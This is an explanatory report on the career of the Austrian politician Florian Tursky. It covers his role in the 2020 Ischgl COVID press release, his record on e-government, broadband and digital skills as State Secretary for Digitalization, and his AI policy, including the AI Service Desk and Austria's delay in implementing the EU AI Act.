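# Florian Tursky's career from Tyrolean politics to Austrian State Secretary for Digitalization

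## Who is Florian Tursky, and how did he reach the federal government?

Florian Tursky is an Austrian politician of the Austrian People's Party (ÖVP), the conservative party that led both the federal government and the state of Tyrol during his rise. He worked for Tyrol's governor, Günther Platter, from 2017 to 2022, first as press officer and from 2018 as head of office. On 11 May 2022 he became State Secretary for Digitalization and Telecommunications in the Finance Ministry in Vienna. He left that post on 13 March 2024 to run for mayor of Innsbruck, but lost the election. He held all these government posts by appointment.

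The ÖVP has supplied every governor of Tyrol since 1945. A job on the governor's staff is about as close to power as a young conservative in Innsbruck can get without standing for election. The state parliament elects the governor (Landeshauptmann), who leads the state government. He also carries out much federal law in the state, including epidemic law, subject to instructions from the responsible federal minister. A head of office (Büroleiter) runs the governor's personal staff, manages the diary, prepares decisions and carries messages between the governor and the administration, but is not in charge of any departments.

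Under Article 78 of Austria's Federal Constitution, state secretaries help a minister conduct the ministry's business and represent the minister in parliament. The federal president appoints them on the chancellor's proposal, as he does ministers. A minister may entrust a state secretary with particular tasks if the state secretary agrees, but the state secretary must still follow the minister's instructions in carrying them out. State secretaries attend cabinet meetings without a vote. CES's *Florian Tursky*, a speaker biography for the Las Vegas technology fair, calls him "Deputy Minister for Digitalization", which is a loose translation, since a state secretary does not automatically stand in for an absent minister.

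### Education and first jobs

Tursky comes from Innsbruck. OpenSanctions, a database of people in public office, lists the Akademisches Gymnasium Innsbruck, a secondary school, and the University for Continuing Education Krems, in Lower Austria, as his places of education. The entry draws on Wikidata, which anyone can edit, so the evidence for the school is thin, but his time at Krems is better documented. According to the FTTH Conference's *Mr. Florian Tursky MSc. MBA participates in*, a speaker biography for a fibre-broadband congress in Vienna, he studied press relations and integrated communication at Krems. Kontrast, an online magazine close to the Social Democrats, describes his degree as a master's in PR and integrated communication.

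The official record of Tursky's (2022) speech in the National Council, the directly elected chamber of parliament, gives his degrees as "MBA MSc". The MSc presumably comes from the communication course, but it is less clear where he took the MBA or what he studied for it. None of these biographies lists a degree from the University of Innsbruck, and he would not have needed one to study at Krems. Krems specialises in part-time courses for people already in work, and its master's courses of this type have long accepted professional experience in place of a first degree.

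Tursky, who is from Innsbruck, entered politics through the ÖVP's youth organisation in Tyrol. According to Kontrast, he also belonged to the Cartellverband (ÖCV), a federation of some fifty Catholic student fraternities that women cannot join, and was its president for a time. The ÖCV has long been a recruiting ground for the ÖVP, and its members tend to keep their ties for life. As its president, he would have known people in the party well beyond Tyrol, though how much this helped him later is guesswork.

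According to the FTTH Conference, he also worked in the private sector, as regional manager of P8 Marketing and chief executive of 3D-Elements, before returning to politics as Platter's press officer. That puts both company jobs before 2017. His degree and most of his known work up to that point were in communication, which made him a more obvious choice for a governor's press office than for a national digital portfolio.

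### In the governor's office

Platter had governed Tyrol since 2008 and had previously been federal minister of defence and of the interior. According to CES, Tursky was his press officer from 2017 to 2018, then his head of office until Tursky moved to Vienna in 2022. As head of office, he helped prepare the governor's decisions.

Neither conference biography mentions Tursky having any part in Tyrol's own digitalization programme in these years, although both were written for technology business audiences, who would have cared. Such a role could help explain why a governor's aide became responsible for digital affairs in the federal government. A head of office is involved in most of what a governor does, so Tursky presumably dealt with the programme, but that does not show that he designed or ran it.

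### The Ischgl message

Much more is on record about a few days in March 2020. Ischgl is a ski resort in western Tyrol known for its après-ski bars. Tourism in the region was up 11% that season on the year before, according to DW's *Did Austrian authorities collude over coronavirus coverup?* (2020), partly because operators were attracting holidaymakers avoiding the epidemic in northern Italy. More than 6,000 tourists from 45 countries later said they had caught the coronavirus in Tyrol, as AFP reported in The Local's *Austria resort ‘downplayed’ Covid risk documents show* (2020).

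Iceland noticed the infections first. The fullest account of what it told Austria is *Bericht der Unabhängigen Expertenkommission* (Hersche, Kern and colleagues, 2020), a six-member expert commission's report on Tyrol's handling of the pandemic. On the evening of 3 March, the tour guide of an Icelandic ski group wrote to a hotel in Ischgl that two of its recent guests had tested positive. Two hours later she added that an infected man who had come from a ski resort in Italy had been on the group's flight home from Munich the previous Saturday. The next day she wrote to another hotel that the travellers did not know where they had caught the virus. Her emails reached senior Tyrolean officials shortly after 16:00 on 5 March.

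By then they had better information, because at 15:58 that afternoon a federal health ministry official had forwarded Tyrol's health directorate a message from the Icelandic health authority about fourteen confirmed cases. It listed their hotels, travel dates and the dates their symptoms began. Eleven of the fourteen had flown home on 29 February and three on 1 March. One of those three had fallen ill on 26 February, in the middle of the holiday.

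The same day, the state's public relations department issued a press release saying that the Icelandic guests had probably caught the virus on the plane home. The local tourism association forwarded it to everyone who rented out rooms in the area. The commission found that most tourism businesses took it seriously as official information with a medical basis.

In a message to the press spokesman, Tursky asked whether first symptoms on 26 February would not "rule out that they were infected on the plane". The news magazine profil reported the message, and Kontrast quoted it when Tursky joined the federal government two years later. Citing profil, Kontrast wrote that Tursky knew the statement was false, that the release went out anyway and that the state never corrected it.

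That is a stronger claim than the quotation supports. Tursky wrote a question, though a leading one, since the German "doch" in it means roughly "surely". It is good evidence that he knew the 26 February date and saw what followed from it. He was right that somebody already ill on 26 February did not catch the virus on a flight on 1 March. But that one case does not settle where the other thirteen caught it. Settling that also requires some view of incubation times and the two separate travel dates, which show that the three people who flew on 1 March could not have met the sick man on the Saturday plane. Tursky's question shows that he had a serious doubt, but he may still have accepted a bad answer from someone who ought to have known better.

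Much depends on the spokesman's reply, but Kontrast does not report it or give the time of Tursky's message. Its remark that the release went out "anyway" implies that Tursky wrote beforehand. If so, he raised the right objection with the right person in time, and either the spokesman overrode him or he let the matter drop. If he wrote afterwards, the message is relevant only to the failure to correct the release, not to the decision to publish it. Kontrast prints no reply from Tursky to the charge.

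Hersche and colleagues called the release, and a second one of 8 March, false and misleading. In their view, the state had not tried to check a private email whose author was only guessing, and someone should have noticed the early symptoms and the different flights. They accepted that these details might have become known only on 6 March, but wrote that the state should then have corrected itself by 8 March at the latest. The second release played down the danger to guests of the Kitzloch, an après-ski bar where an employee had tested positive the day before. It described a waiter as a barkeeper, who would normally have less contact with guests, and the commission took this as a sign of an effort to make the situation in Ischgl look less serious than it was.

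The commission's account of how the first release was written does not involve Tursky. Public relations staff wrote it from information supplied by the state's crisis command, and the state's health director, Franz Katzgraber, approved the draft. Katzgraber told the commission he had known that there were two flights, but that the Icelanders had dined together and might have infected one another beforehand. He had thought infection in Tyrol unlikely because there was no known case in Ischgl, and he accused the media of distorting his message. The shared dinner does little to support his view, because guests who infected one another over dinner in Ischgl would have done so in Tyrol. Franz Allerberger, a public health expert, testified that he considered infection on the plane impossible given the incubation times, and that he had not seen a documented case of it in twenty years.

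At 17:41 on 5 March, the foreign ministry forwarded a letter from the Austrian ambassador in Copenhagen to Platter's office, among others. The letter warned that Iceland had classed Ischgl as a high-risk area and was advising against unnecessary travel there. Tursky ran Platter's office, but he may not have seen the letter himself. Platter told the commission that he had learned of the Icelandic emails that day, contacted the crisis command at once and spoken to the federal health minister.

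It is hard to say how much harm the release did. According to the commission, it made no difference to the district authority responsible for Ischgl, which began to trace Icelandic guests on 5 March. The authority's doctor went beyond the federal testing rules and had anyone with flu-like symptoms tested, which revealed the waiter's infection on 7 March. But people in the crisis command discussed the plane theory and found it a relief. The authorities closed the Kitzloch on 9 March, after sixteen staff and contacts tested positive, and decided the next day to shut the other après-ski bars. Guests who arrived in the meantime had an official statement suggesting that the infections came from outside the resort.

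In May 2020 the state answered its critics with a chronology of 5 to 13 March, promising that the health authorities could document every detail. The chronology, Land Tirol's *Coronavirus* (2020), does not mention the plane theory. In it, the state said that it had lacked the sick Icelanders' data on 5 March. Their names did not arrive until 6 March, but the state already had their hotels and the dates on which they fell ill, including the date in Tursky's question. AFP reported that state officials repeatedly maintained they had made no mistakes and had acted correctly on the information they had at the time.

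At most, Tursky can fairly be faulted for the silence afterwards. He had spotted the flaw and worked alongside the governor, yet the state did not correct the statement. It is not known whether he pressed for a correction in private. The commission, which had no mandate to rule on anyone's guilt, did not blame him for the omission. He remained head of office for two more years.

### The reshuffle of May 2022

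The opening in Vienna came suddenly on 9 May 2022, when the ÖVP ministers Elisabeth Köstinger (agriculture, regions and tourism) and Margarete Schramböck (digital and economic affairs) resigned within hours of each other. Karl Nehammer, chancellor since the previous December, redistributed their work. Martin Kocher, the labour minister, took on the economy. Norbert Totschnig, director of the ÖVP's farmers' league, got agriculture, and the hotelier Susanne Kraus-Winkler became state secretary for tourism under Kocher.

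That left no one in charge of digital affairs, and Nehammer gave them to Tursky, as state secretary under the finance minister, Magnus Brunner. Tursky also took over telecommunications and broadband from Köstinger's ministry, so his portfolio combined responsibilities from each of the departing ministers. President Alexander Van der Bellen swore him in on 11 May.

Nehammer's reasons for choosing Tursky can only be inferred. Regional balance may be one, since the ÖVP is an alliance of strong state parties and occupational leagues that all expect a share of government posts, and Schramböck was a Tyrolean. It may explain the choice better than Kontrast's view of the reshuffle as a victory for large farmers and hotel chains, which fits Totschnig and Kraus-Winkler but hardly explains the appointment of a press officer turned head of office. Tursky had Platter's confidence and had run a politician's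 office for four years. He lacked the industry background of Schramböck, who had headed the telecoms company A1, but a state secretary with a minister above him could perhaps do without it. The timing also suited him, as Platter left office that autumn.

When Tursky introduced himself to the National Council on 18 May, he reminded members how far the pandemic had pushed people's contacts online. On 2 June he spoke to the Federal Council, which represents the states. There Tursky (2022) thanked Nehammer and Brunner for their trust and told members that the states were especially important for digitalization and broadband expansion.

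Brunner's Finance Ministry did not legally take over digital affairs until 18 July 2022, however, when an amendment to the law setting out ministries' responsibilities took effect. For nearly ten weeks, Tursky therefore publicly represented a policy field that still belonged to Schramböck's old ministry, by then under Kocher, while he served under Brunner. The arrangement drew a constitutional objection in the Federal Council.

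Under Article 78, a state secretary's authority derives entirely from the minister he assists, and Brunner could not instruct Tursky on matters outside his own portfolio. Tursky's appointment was probably still sound, because nothing in the article prevents a finance minister from having a state secretary, whatever the title. But anything Tursky did officially on digital matters before 18 July was open to doubt. After that date, Brunner had legal responsibility for those matters, and Tursky could act on them under his instructions.

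## What did he set out to do as State Secretary, and what was achieved?

In his first speech to the National Council, on 18 May 2022, Tursky repeated the government's goal of gigabit internet throughout Austria by 2030. Two weeks later, he told the Federal Council that his job was to coordinate digital policy across the ministries and with the states and municipalities. He named online public services, broadband and the population's digital skills as priorities for his first months.

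"Coordination" was a realistic description of his role, since he could not give orders to other ministers, let alone to the states. It also makes his record harder to judge, because others were partly responsible for almost everything he announced.

### Public services online

Tursky told the Federal Council that he wanted almost all official procedures to be available online by 2024. A year later, the federal government's *Digital Austria Act* narrowed the 2024 goal to the most essential procedures, and only where online handling was legal and made sense. The government could hardly miss this target, since it decides which procedures are essential.

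The Digital Austria Act is a work programme of 117 measures, not a law, and went to the cabinet on 1 June 2023. In the covering paper, Bundeskanzleramt's *Digital Austria Act für mehr Wohlstand, Sicherheit und neue Chancen durch Innovation* (2023), the government leaders made Tursky the coordinator, left the work to the responsible ministers and put off questions of priority and money until the budget talks. Karl-Arthur Arlamovsky (2023), who sat in the Federal Council for the liberal opposition party NEOS, called the Act little more than a new version of the government programme, with projects already under way gathered into a new document.

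Tursky conceded much of this in the same debate, on 13 July. According to the Austrian parliament's minutes, he agreed that it was a paper of intentions and that some of the work was already in progress. He looked forward to carrying out the measures "in the coming years", but left office eight months later.

One of its principles was "mobile first": ministries should plan for phone use from the start. In the medium term, all services should work well on phones and connect to the official app, Digitales Amt, through a single login, where sensible and technically possible. The app existed before Tursky took office, but he extended it. His ministry announced the new functions in a January 2024 press release, Bundesministerium für Finanzen's *Tursky* (2024). Until then, users could only change their main residence in the app. Now they could also register and deregister second homes, order birth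 certificates free of charge and receive a notification when official post arrived. The ministry counted more than two million users and over 200 online procedures, but gave no total against which to judge "almost all".

*Digital Decade* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2025) puts the mobile-friendliness of Austria's digital public services at 99.7%. Without a figure from before 2023, it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

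Tursky had also promised that people would be able to carry every card in their wallet on their phone. The digital driving licence came out in October 2022, five months into his term. He had mentioned it as forthcoming in his first speech, so he probably inherited it close to completion. By January 2024, people had activated over 550,000. The Digital Austria Act scheduled the vehicle registration, the health insurance card, school and student cards and several others to be added by the end of 2024. When the ministry announced the new app functions, it was still promising the vehicle registration for later that year.

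Most of this depends on ID Austria, the state's electronic identity, which people use to log in to services and sign documents. It was supposed to replace an older phone signature by 2020, but it was still in pilot operation in May 2022, the month Tursky took office, according to the Court of Audit (Rechnungshof, *Elektronischer Identitätsnachweis*, 2023). The auditors heard that full operation would begin on 30 June 2023. That date slipped as well, and by September Tursky was giving the end of the year as the new date. An opposition speaker in the National Council called the project badly overdue (Parlament Österreich, 2023). Süleyman Zorba, an MP for the Greens, the ÖVP's coalition partner, accepted the auditors' criticisms as correct (Zorba, 2023).

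The changeover came in December 2023, about four years late. More than two years of that delay had built up before Tursky took office, and about nineteen months fell during his term. The system had problems at first. Rechnungshof's follow-up audit, *Elektronischer Identitätsnachweis (E-ID); Follow-up-Überprüfung* (2026), cites media reports that people found the app hard to use. It also found that the system was available 97.36% of the time in January 2024, below the agreed minimum of 99%.

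Logins and signatures still rose from 48 million in 2023, including those with the old phone signature, to 97 million in 2024, and registrations reached 4.12 million. The 2024 total works out to about eleven uses per inhabitant, very few by Nordic standards. *E-Government* (2023), by the free-market think tank Agenda Austria, puts the yearly figure at 133 in Finland and 638 in Sweden.

The best outside check on the 2024 promise is an EU score, from 0 to 100, for how far citizens can deal with the authorities online. Austria scored 78.4 for 2022 and 80.7 for 2023, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2024* (2024), which called the country's digital public services average. The Commission's *Digital Decade 2025 country reports* (2025) put Austria's score for 2024 at 80.8. The EU average overtook it, rising from 79.4 to 82.3 in a year. The share of the population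 using e-government barely changed between 2022 and 2024, from 78.5% to 78.7%.

So Austria did not get almost all procedures online by 2024, or at least not in a form that the EU's testers could find. The next government also seems to have considered the goal unmet. Its programme for 2025 to 2029 again included the aim of letting everyone handle all official procedures online, according to the Rechnungshof.

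### The second broadband billion

The "second broadband billion" was 1.4 billion euros, intended for regions where companies would not build fast networks without a subsidy. When Tursky presented it to the Federal Council, he had been in office for three weeks and the first call for applications was already open, so his predecessor must have done the planning. Tursky described that call, worth 660 million euros, as the largest Austria had ever held. While he was in office, applications reached a record volume and the government added 300 million euros to the call.

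In July 2023 Tursky (2023) told the Federal Council that Austria needed the money because it had lacked a strategy for decades. His conservative party had been in government for most of that time. He said that when the state was privatising networks, it might have done better to build a common fibre network with the federal states and municipalities. It had left the job to private companies instead, which he now thought a mistake. He added that good mobile coverage had long kept demand for fixed lines low.

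The table shows the share of Austrian households with access to each kind of connection. The 2025 figures come from the European Commission's *Digital Decade Short Country Report 2026* (2026).

| Share of households covered | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | EU average 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabit-capable fixed network | 54.8% | 67.6% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 85.5% |
| Fibre to the building | 36.6% | 41.0% | 44.8% | 50.9% | 74.1% |
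| 5G mobile | 91.7% | 96.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

Gigabit coverage rose by almost 13 percentage points in 2023, Tursky's only full calendar year in office, but the subsidies don't account for all of that increase. Fibre coverage grew by only about four points. Much of the rest probably came from cable companies upgrading existing lines, since the European Commission later attributed a slowdown in the rollout mainly to the end of such upgrades.

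Thinly populated areas are a fairer test, since that is where the subsidies went. Gigabit coverage there rose from 36% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, against an EU average of 62%. It grew faster than in the EU as a whole, but from a much lower base. Fibre takes years to lay after a company wins a grant, so some of the gains since 2024 presumably result from funding calls during Tursky's time in office.

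The goal for 2030 looks doubtful. According to the European Commission's 2025 report, the subsidy programmes were on course to bring gigabit coverage to at least 76%, but some 440,000 households on old copper lines had no firm prospect of an upgrade. In autumn 2024, the government opened another call, worth 275 million euros, which the next government could not afford to carry out. Tursky can hardly be blamed for this, since he had left half a year before the call opened. According to the minutes of Parlament Österreich on the 2025 and 2026 budgets, one speaker promised that the funds would be provided later, and another pleaded for interim financing so that building could continue without a break.

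Many people do not want fibre even where it is available. In the Digital Austria Act, the government noted that a third of private households stayed with mobile internet, often because it was good enough and installing a fibre line meant digging up the garden. The government proposed a voucher to encourage them to switch. In 2026 the European Commission was still urging Austria to narrow the gap between the fibre available and the fibre in use.

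### Digital skills and the 4,500 workshops

In June 2022 Tursky said that 34% of Austrians lacked basic digital skills, although 90% of jobs required them. He wanted new initiatives from kindergarten onwards. Digital education was already due to become a compulsory school subject that autumn.

His own contribution came a year later, in June 2023, when he and Brunner presented a national skills strategy. Bundesministerium für Finanzen's *Brunner/Tursky* (2023) lists its eight priorities, which included a common framework for describing digital skills, training for teachers of adults and a funding call to tackle the shortage of IT specialists. The most visible part of the strategy was "Digital Überall" (digital everywhere), a programme of free workshops in every municipality in Austria.

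Tursky then promised more workshops. In July 2023 he promised 3,500 in the coming year alone, and on 31 January 2024 he told the National Council that there would be 4,500 "this year alone", with a strong focus on artificial intelligence (Tursky, 2024).

From March to December 2024, the initiative held 1,784 workshops, only 40% of the figure Tursky gave parliament. *Evaluierung der „Digital Überall“-Initiative* (Bergmann, Enengl and Hosner, 2024) counts 730 between March and June, and AIT's *Evaluierung der “Digital Überall” Workshops* (2025) gives 1,054 for the second half of the year. Austria has around 2,100 municipalities, so there were too few workshops to hold one in each.

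By September 2024, Bergmann and colleagues were describing the 4,500 workshops as a target for March 2024 to the end of 2025. Tursky may have mistakenly announced a two-year plan as a one-year plan, or someone may have extended the plan after he left. The workshops continued, and there have now been more than 5,500, including those of a follow-up programme, according to Digital Austria, the government's digital policy website. The government therefore delivered what he had announced, but over a longer period.

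It is less clear how much the workshops achieved. A pilot phase in late 2023 drew 8,544 people to 753 workshops, and the 2024 workshops drew nearly 16,000 more. More than two million Austrians lacked basic skills at the time, so even if every participant was one of them, the programme reached about one in a hundred. It does seem to have reached people whom other courses had not. According to AIT, a research institute, more than half of the participants in the second half of 2024 had attended no comparable course in the previous three years, and 78% were very satisfied. Participants most often wished for more time. But these findings come from a questionnaire, and nobody tested participants' skills before and after the workshops.

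The share of Austrians with at least basic digital skills rose from 64.7% in 2023 to 69.8% in 2025, well above the EU average of 60.4%. The workshops had so few participants that they can have contributed very little to that rise. Austria had aimed for everyone to have at least basic digital skills by 2030, but in 2024 the authorities cut the target to 80%, the same as the EU's.

### Late on the Data Governance Act

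Coordination failed most plainly over the Data Governance Act, an EU regulation meant to make public bodies' data easier to reuse. It applied from 24 September 2023, and member states had to name the authorities responsible. In July 2023 Arlamovsky complained that Austrian ministries were still arguing over which should take charge. The cabinet dealt with the question in Bundeskanzleramt's *Festlegung der Zuständigkeit für das EU-Datengesetz („Data Act“) und den Daten-Governance-Rechtsakt* (2023).

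In January 2024, after the NEOS MP Douglas Hoyos raised the matter, Tursky admitted that Austria was behind. He said he had received the task only a few months earlier, which is a fair defence for the regulation. He also promised a new data strategy, naming the responsible bodies, by the end of March, but he left office on 13 March. The defence is weaker for the strategy, because the Digital Austria Act had given him the job of writing one for the administration in June 2023.

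### Praise and criticism

When Tursky announced his resignation, the Federation of Austrian Industries (Industriellenvereinigung) called his time in office a success. Its secretary general, Christoph Neumayer, credited him with the comprehensive implementation of e-government and said that broadband expansion had finally got moving. Farewell statements are usually favourable, and the federation was an interest group that wanted fast networks and hoped to work well with his successor, Claudia Plakolm. "Comprehensive" is hard to reconcile with the EU scores. The broadband claim is better supported, though Tursky was expanding a programme that others had designed.

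Arlamovsky's criticism of the Digital Austria Act is more convincing, but it overlooks how Tursky had described his job. Tursky told the Federal Council that the Act was meant to stop states and ministries working in opposite directions, as they sometimes had. In June 2023 the federal government, the states and the municipalities also agreed on a joint e-government strategy, which Brunner (2023) put to the cabinet in *E-Government Strategie Österreich 2023*. Tursky said he was especially proud of that agreement because services had to become simpler, more convenient and more secure. The agreement did not itself put any forms online, but a coordinator without the power to give orders could help bring it about.

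According to Digital Austria (2025), the next government decided in June 2025 to develop the Digital Austria Act into a version 2.0 as its common digital strategy.

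## What did he want for AI in Austria, and what became of it?

In early 2024, shortly before he left office, Tursky explained his AI policy to parliament in two speeches on a bill to set up an advice office, the AI Service Desk (KI-Servicestelle). In the National Council on 31 January, he recalled that the EU's AI Act had been a minor item at his first council meeting in June 2022, and that nobody in the media had cared when he talked about it. Then ChatGPT came out that November, and anyone with a phone could try AI. He regretted that it had taken an American company to bring this about, and said so again two weeks later in the Federal Council.

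The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk of their use. EU negotiators settled its content in December 2023, but the EU had not yet formally adopted it when Tursky was preparing Austria for it. It entered into force in August 2024, more than four months after he left office.

### Opportunities first

In the Federal Council on 15 February, Tursky (2024) said the opportunities of AI should come first, but the risks should not be ignored. He hoped AI would advance research and medicine and help keep Austria competitive while Europe was caught between China and India on one side and the United States on the other.

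He called his counterweight to this "digital humanism". The term is associated with a group of Viennese computer scientists who demanded in a 2019 manifesto that people shape technology according to human values. Tursky used it loosely, to mean that people should stay at the centre of digitalization and that the rules and legal norms of the offline world should not be lost.

The risks he named were deepfakes, fake news, cybercrime and threats to workers' rights, and he expected AI in the workplace to keep politicians very busy. He did not mention loss of control over AI systems or any catastrophic risk in either speech. He brought up the Terminator only as something people used to think of before they had tried ChatGPT. Both speeches were about an advice office, so they are weak evidence of what he thought about such dangers, or whether he thought about them at all.

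He praised the AI Act for classifying uses of AI rather than AI itself, an approach he called highly intelligent. He described a pyramid with four levels. The table uses his names for the levels. Its examples and duties come mostly from *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, the Rechnungshof's audit of AI in the federal administration.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, manipulation of people | Ban |
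| High | Recruitment, critical infrastructure, life and health insurance | Risk management, sound data, documentation, human oversight, registration |
| Medium | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to disclose that AI is involved |
| Low | Spam filters, video games | No special duties |

Tursky wanted to ban social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse as a result, because he thought it did not fit Europe's view of human beings. He had little need to fight for this, since the European Commission had already proposed a ban in 2021, though at first only for public authorities. He thought the most important rule for ordinary users would be the requirement that people always be told when they are dealing with an AI.

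The pyramid leaves out the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which the Rechnungshof lists as a separate category. Developers must document these models however they are used. If a model poses a "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These rules apply to the technology itself, so Tursky's description of the Act was incomplete. They also come closest to the question of control, as the Act's preamble mentions the difficulty of keeping such models aligned with human intentions. Tursky may have left them out because the European Commission enforces them, not the member states.

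### Did he bring in insurance?

Tursky told the Federal Council that he had personally brought in insurance as a high-risk use of AI, because he did not want companies to use AI there without limits. The final text is narrower, covering only AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not cover car or household insurance, or software that only handles claims.

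The timing does not fit well either. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not list insurance. That November, half a year before Tursky took office, a draft from the Slovenian Council presidency added a broad entry covering premiums, underwriting and claims. The member states' common position of December 2022 kept only life and health insurance. Tursky had been in office for seven months by then, so he may well have argued for keeping insurance on the list, or for a broader entry than the one that survived.

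Little besides his word shows what Austria did, since national delegations negotiate such lists largely behind closed doors. His account to the National Council is easier to believe, because he said only that he had fought for limits on AI in insurance and that not everybody had been pleased.

### How the AI Service Desk works

The legal basis is section 20c of the KommAustria Act, the law on Austria's media authority, with a companion provision in the Telecommunications Act. According to JUSLINE's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*, an online copy of the section, it has been in force since 1 January 2024. Parliament was still debating the bill in February, so the section took effect retroactively.

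The law places the desk at RTR, the regulatory company for broadcasting and telecommunications. RTR's two managing directors, one for media and one for telecommunications and post, are jointly responsible for it. The desk must provide information and advice on AI and run a website presenting AI projects, especially publicly funded ones. For the media sector, the law also lists guides, studies, publications, specialist events and regular contact with companies.

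If the telecommunications side takes up a question involving media policy or diversity of opinion, its director needs the media director's agreement. If the work is directly connected with media regulation or subsidies, the chair of KommAustria must agree beforehand. Section 20c does not give the desk power to inspect a product, order a company to change it or impose a fine.

RTR receives 700,000 euros a year from the federal budget for this work. The amount is adjusted for inflation from 2026, and RTR must account for the money every April. It might pay for six to eight specialists, with some left over for events and studies. That is a reasonable budget for an advice office, but a market regulator would need far more.

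An eleven-member advisory board supports the desk. The chancellor appoints three members and the finance minister eight, all for four-year terms. Members must have excellent knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology, and they receive only their expenses. The government presented the board's experts in December 2023, before parliament had voted on whether to create it.

Tursky meant the desk to become an AI authority (KI-Behörde) with legal powers once the AI Act was in force. Zorba (2024), speaking for the Greens, likewise listed certification and market surveillance among its tasks "in the more distant future". Section 20c does not provide for this change, so it would take another law. Tursky left office four weeks after his speech to the Federal Council.

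### What it can do for a small firm

Tursky said the desk was mainly for small and medium-sized companies, which, unlike large technology companies, could not afford hundreds of lawyers to tell them what the AI Act allowed. He promised them legal certainty and told the National Council that the desk would soon enable Austria to certify AI products for sale throughout Europe.

Suppose a firm in Linz with ten employees sells software that sorts job applications and ranks the candidates, and it asks the desk whether the AI Act applies. The desk can explain that recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and that the exceptions for minor auxiliary tasks do not cover a product that profiles applicants. It can also go through the firm's duties: checking the training data for bias, writing the technical documentation and instructions, and designing the software so that a human can oversee it.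 This advice is useful, particularly for a firm with no legal department, but it does not bind an authority or a court that later takes a different view.

Before selling the software, the firm has to show that it meets the requirements. Under the Act, this conformity assessment is either an internal check by the provider or an examination by an outside testing organisation, known as a notified body. For recruitment software, the internal check is enough. The firm examines its own product, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. It can then sell the product in all member states.

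So nobody in Vienna would certify this software, even if Austria had an AI authority. A competitor in Portugal would follow the same procedure and have the same access to the European market, so the Austrian firm would gain little of the competitive advantage Tursky promised. Good advice might help it reach the market faster.

His claim makes more sense for products that need an outside examination, such as some biometric systems and many medical devices. But a notified body, often a private company, normally issues the certificate. The state approves and supervises these bodies through a "notifying authority". If Austria had set up this authority early, Austrian testing organisations might have gained a head start. However, a firm can also use a notified body in another member state, and the certificate is valid in Austria.

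An authority becomes essential once the software is on the market. If a rejected applicant suspects that the ranking put her at a disadvantage, a market surveillance authority can take her complaint, demand the documentation, have the product corrected or withdrawn, and impose a fine. Tursky told the Federal Council that people who felt unfairly treated, for instance in recruitment, could turn to the desk once it had become an authority.

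### Objections in parliament

Hoyos, the NEOS MP who had raised the delay over the Data Governance Act, complained that Austria tended to be late in applying EU digital law. Tursky replied that Austria was not late this time, because it was acting before the AI Act was in force. He said only Spain and the Netherlands were as far along. The comparison with Spain was generous to Austria, because Spain had created a dedicated supervisory agency in 2023, while Austria was setting up an advice office.

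Another complaint was that the advisory board had no seats for the "social partners", the employers' and employees' organisations that traditionally help shape Austrian economic policy. Tursky called this a misunderstanding. He said the board was meant to give the desk scientific advice, and the social partners would have their say when the government revised its 2021 national AI strategy. He had sent members an organisation chart the day before to explain the structure. He also promised the Federal Council a separate forum for the social partners, NGOs and data protection advocates.

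The law does not support such a neat separation. According to JUSLINE, the board's tasks include advising the government on the AI strategy and on its goals, priorities and measures. Zorba told the National Council that the board would help develop the strategy further. The critics were therefore right that the board had a political role. Tursky could still argue that a panel of independent experts is worth having and that interest groups can make their case elsewhere, but section 20c guarantees the experts a place and does not mention the forum.

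In the Federal Council, a member named Obrecht spoke about people's fears of AI. Tursky replied that many of his points were about the relationship between large platforms and their users. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, dealt with that, and KommAustria was responsible for enforcing it in Austria.

### The missing authority

Austria missed the AI Act's 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority and to set penalties.

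The idea of expanding the desk into a single AI authority had already lost support by then. Within months of Tursky's departure, and before the Act entered into force in August 2024, officials in the Chancellery's digital section told the Rechnungshof that they planned to divide the work among several existing bodies. The plan makes some sense because banks, medical devices and data protection already have their own supervisors, but it also meant that more institutions and ministries had to agree.

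According to *KI-Strategie Österreich*, a consultant's blog post (Januschewsky, 2026), Alexander Pröll admitted the delay to the newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten in summer 2025. Pröll, also of the ÖVP, is the state secretary now responsible for digitalization. He reportedly promised a solution by the end of that summer and a working authority in the autumn.

In April 2026 the Greens, by then in opposition, put fifteen questions to the government. Zorba (2026) wrote in *Wo bleibt die Umsetzung des AI Acts?* that Austria had still named no authority and was among the last in the EU, along with Greece, Bulgaria and Romania. He pointed out that companies were already using AI. One Austrian bank used AI credit checks to grant consumer loans of up to 40,000 euros fully automatically. He also cited a 2025 RTR study, which found that two thirds of companies with more than 50 employees used AI in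 their personnel departments. In recruitment, choosing and assessing applicants was among the main uses.

The answers came on 2 June. Vice-Chancellor Babler (2026) replied in a single sentence that his ministry, which covers media, was not responsible. Chancellor Stocker (2026) wrote that the ministries were still coordinating a draft law, which would also contain the penalties. He gave no date for it and no figures for money or staff, because budget talks were under way. He did not answer Zorba's question about whether Austria had sent the Commission the required report on its authorities' resources.

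Asked who was checking high-risk AI in the meantime, Stocker replied that the AI Act added to existing supervision rather than replacing it. Banks, for example, remained subject to financial law. Since November 2024 Austria had also been naming bodies that protect fundamental rights, which could request information about AI systems as part of their existing work. The duties for high-risk systems did not apply yet. These points are fair, but the Act's bans, including the one on social scoring that Tursky had stressed, had applied since February 2025, and Austria had no authority in place to enforce them under the Act.

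The EU then gave companies more time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit checks from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Member states also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI under official supervision, according to the law firm VdA.

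Other rules still start to apply in 2026. People who publish deepfakes have had to label them since August. From 2 December the EU also bans AI systems that produce depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. When the amendment appeared, Austria was almost a year late in naming its authorities, and the postponements did not remedy that.

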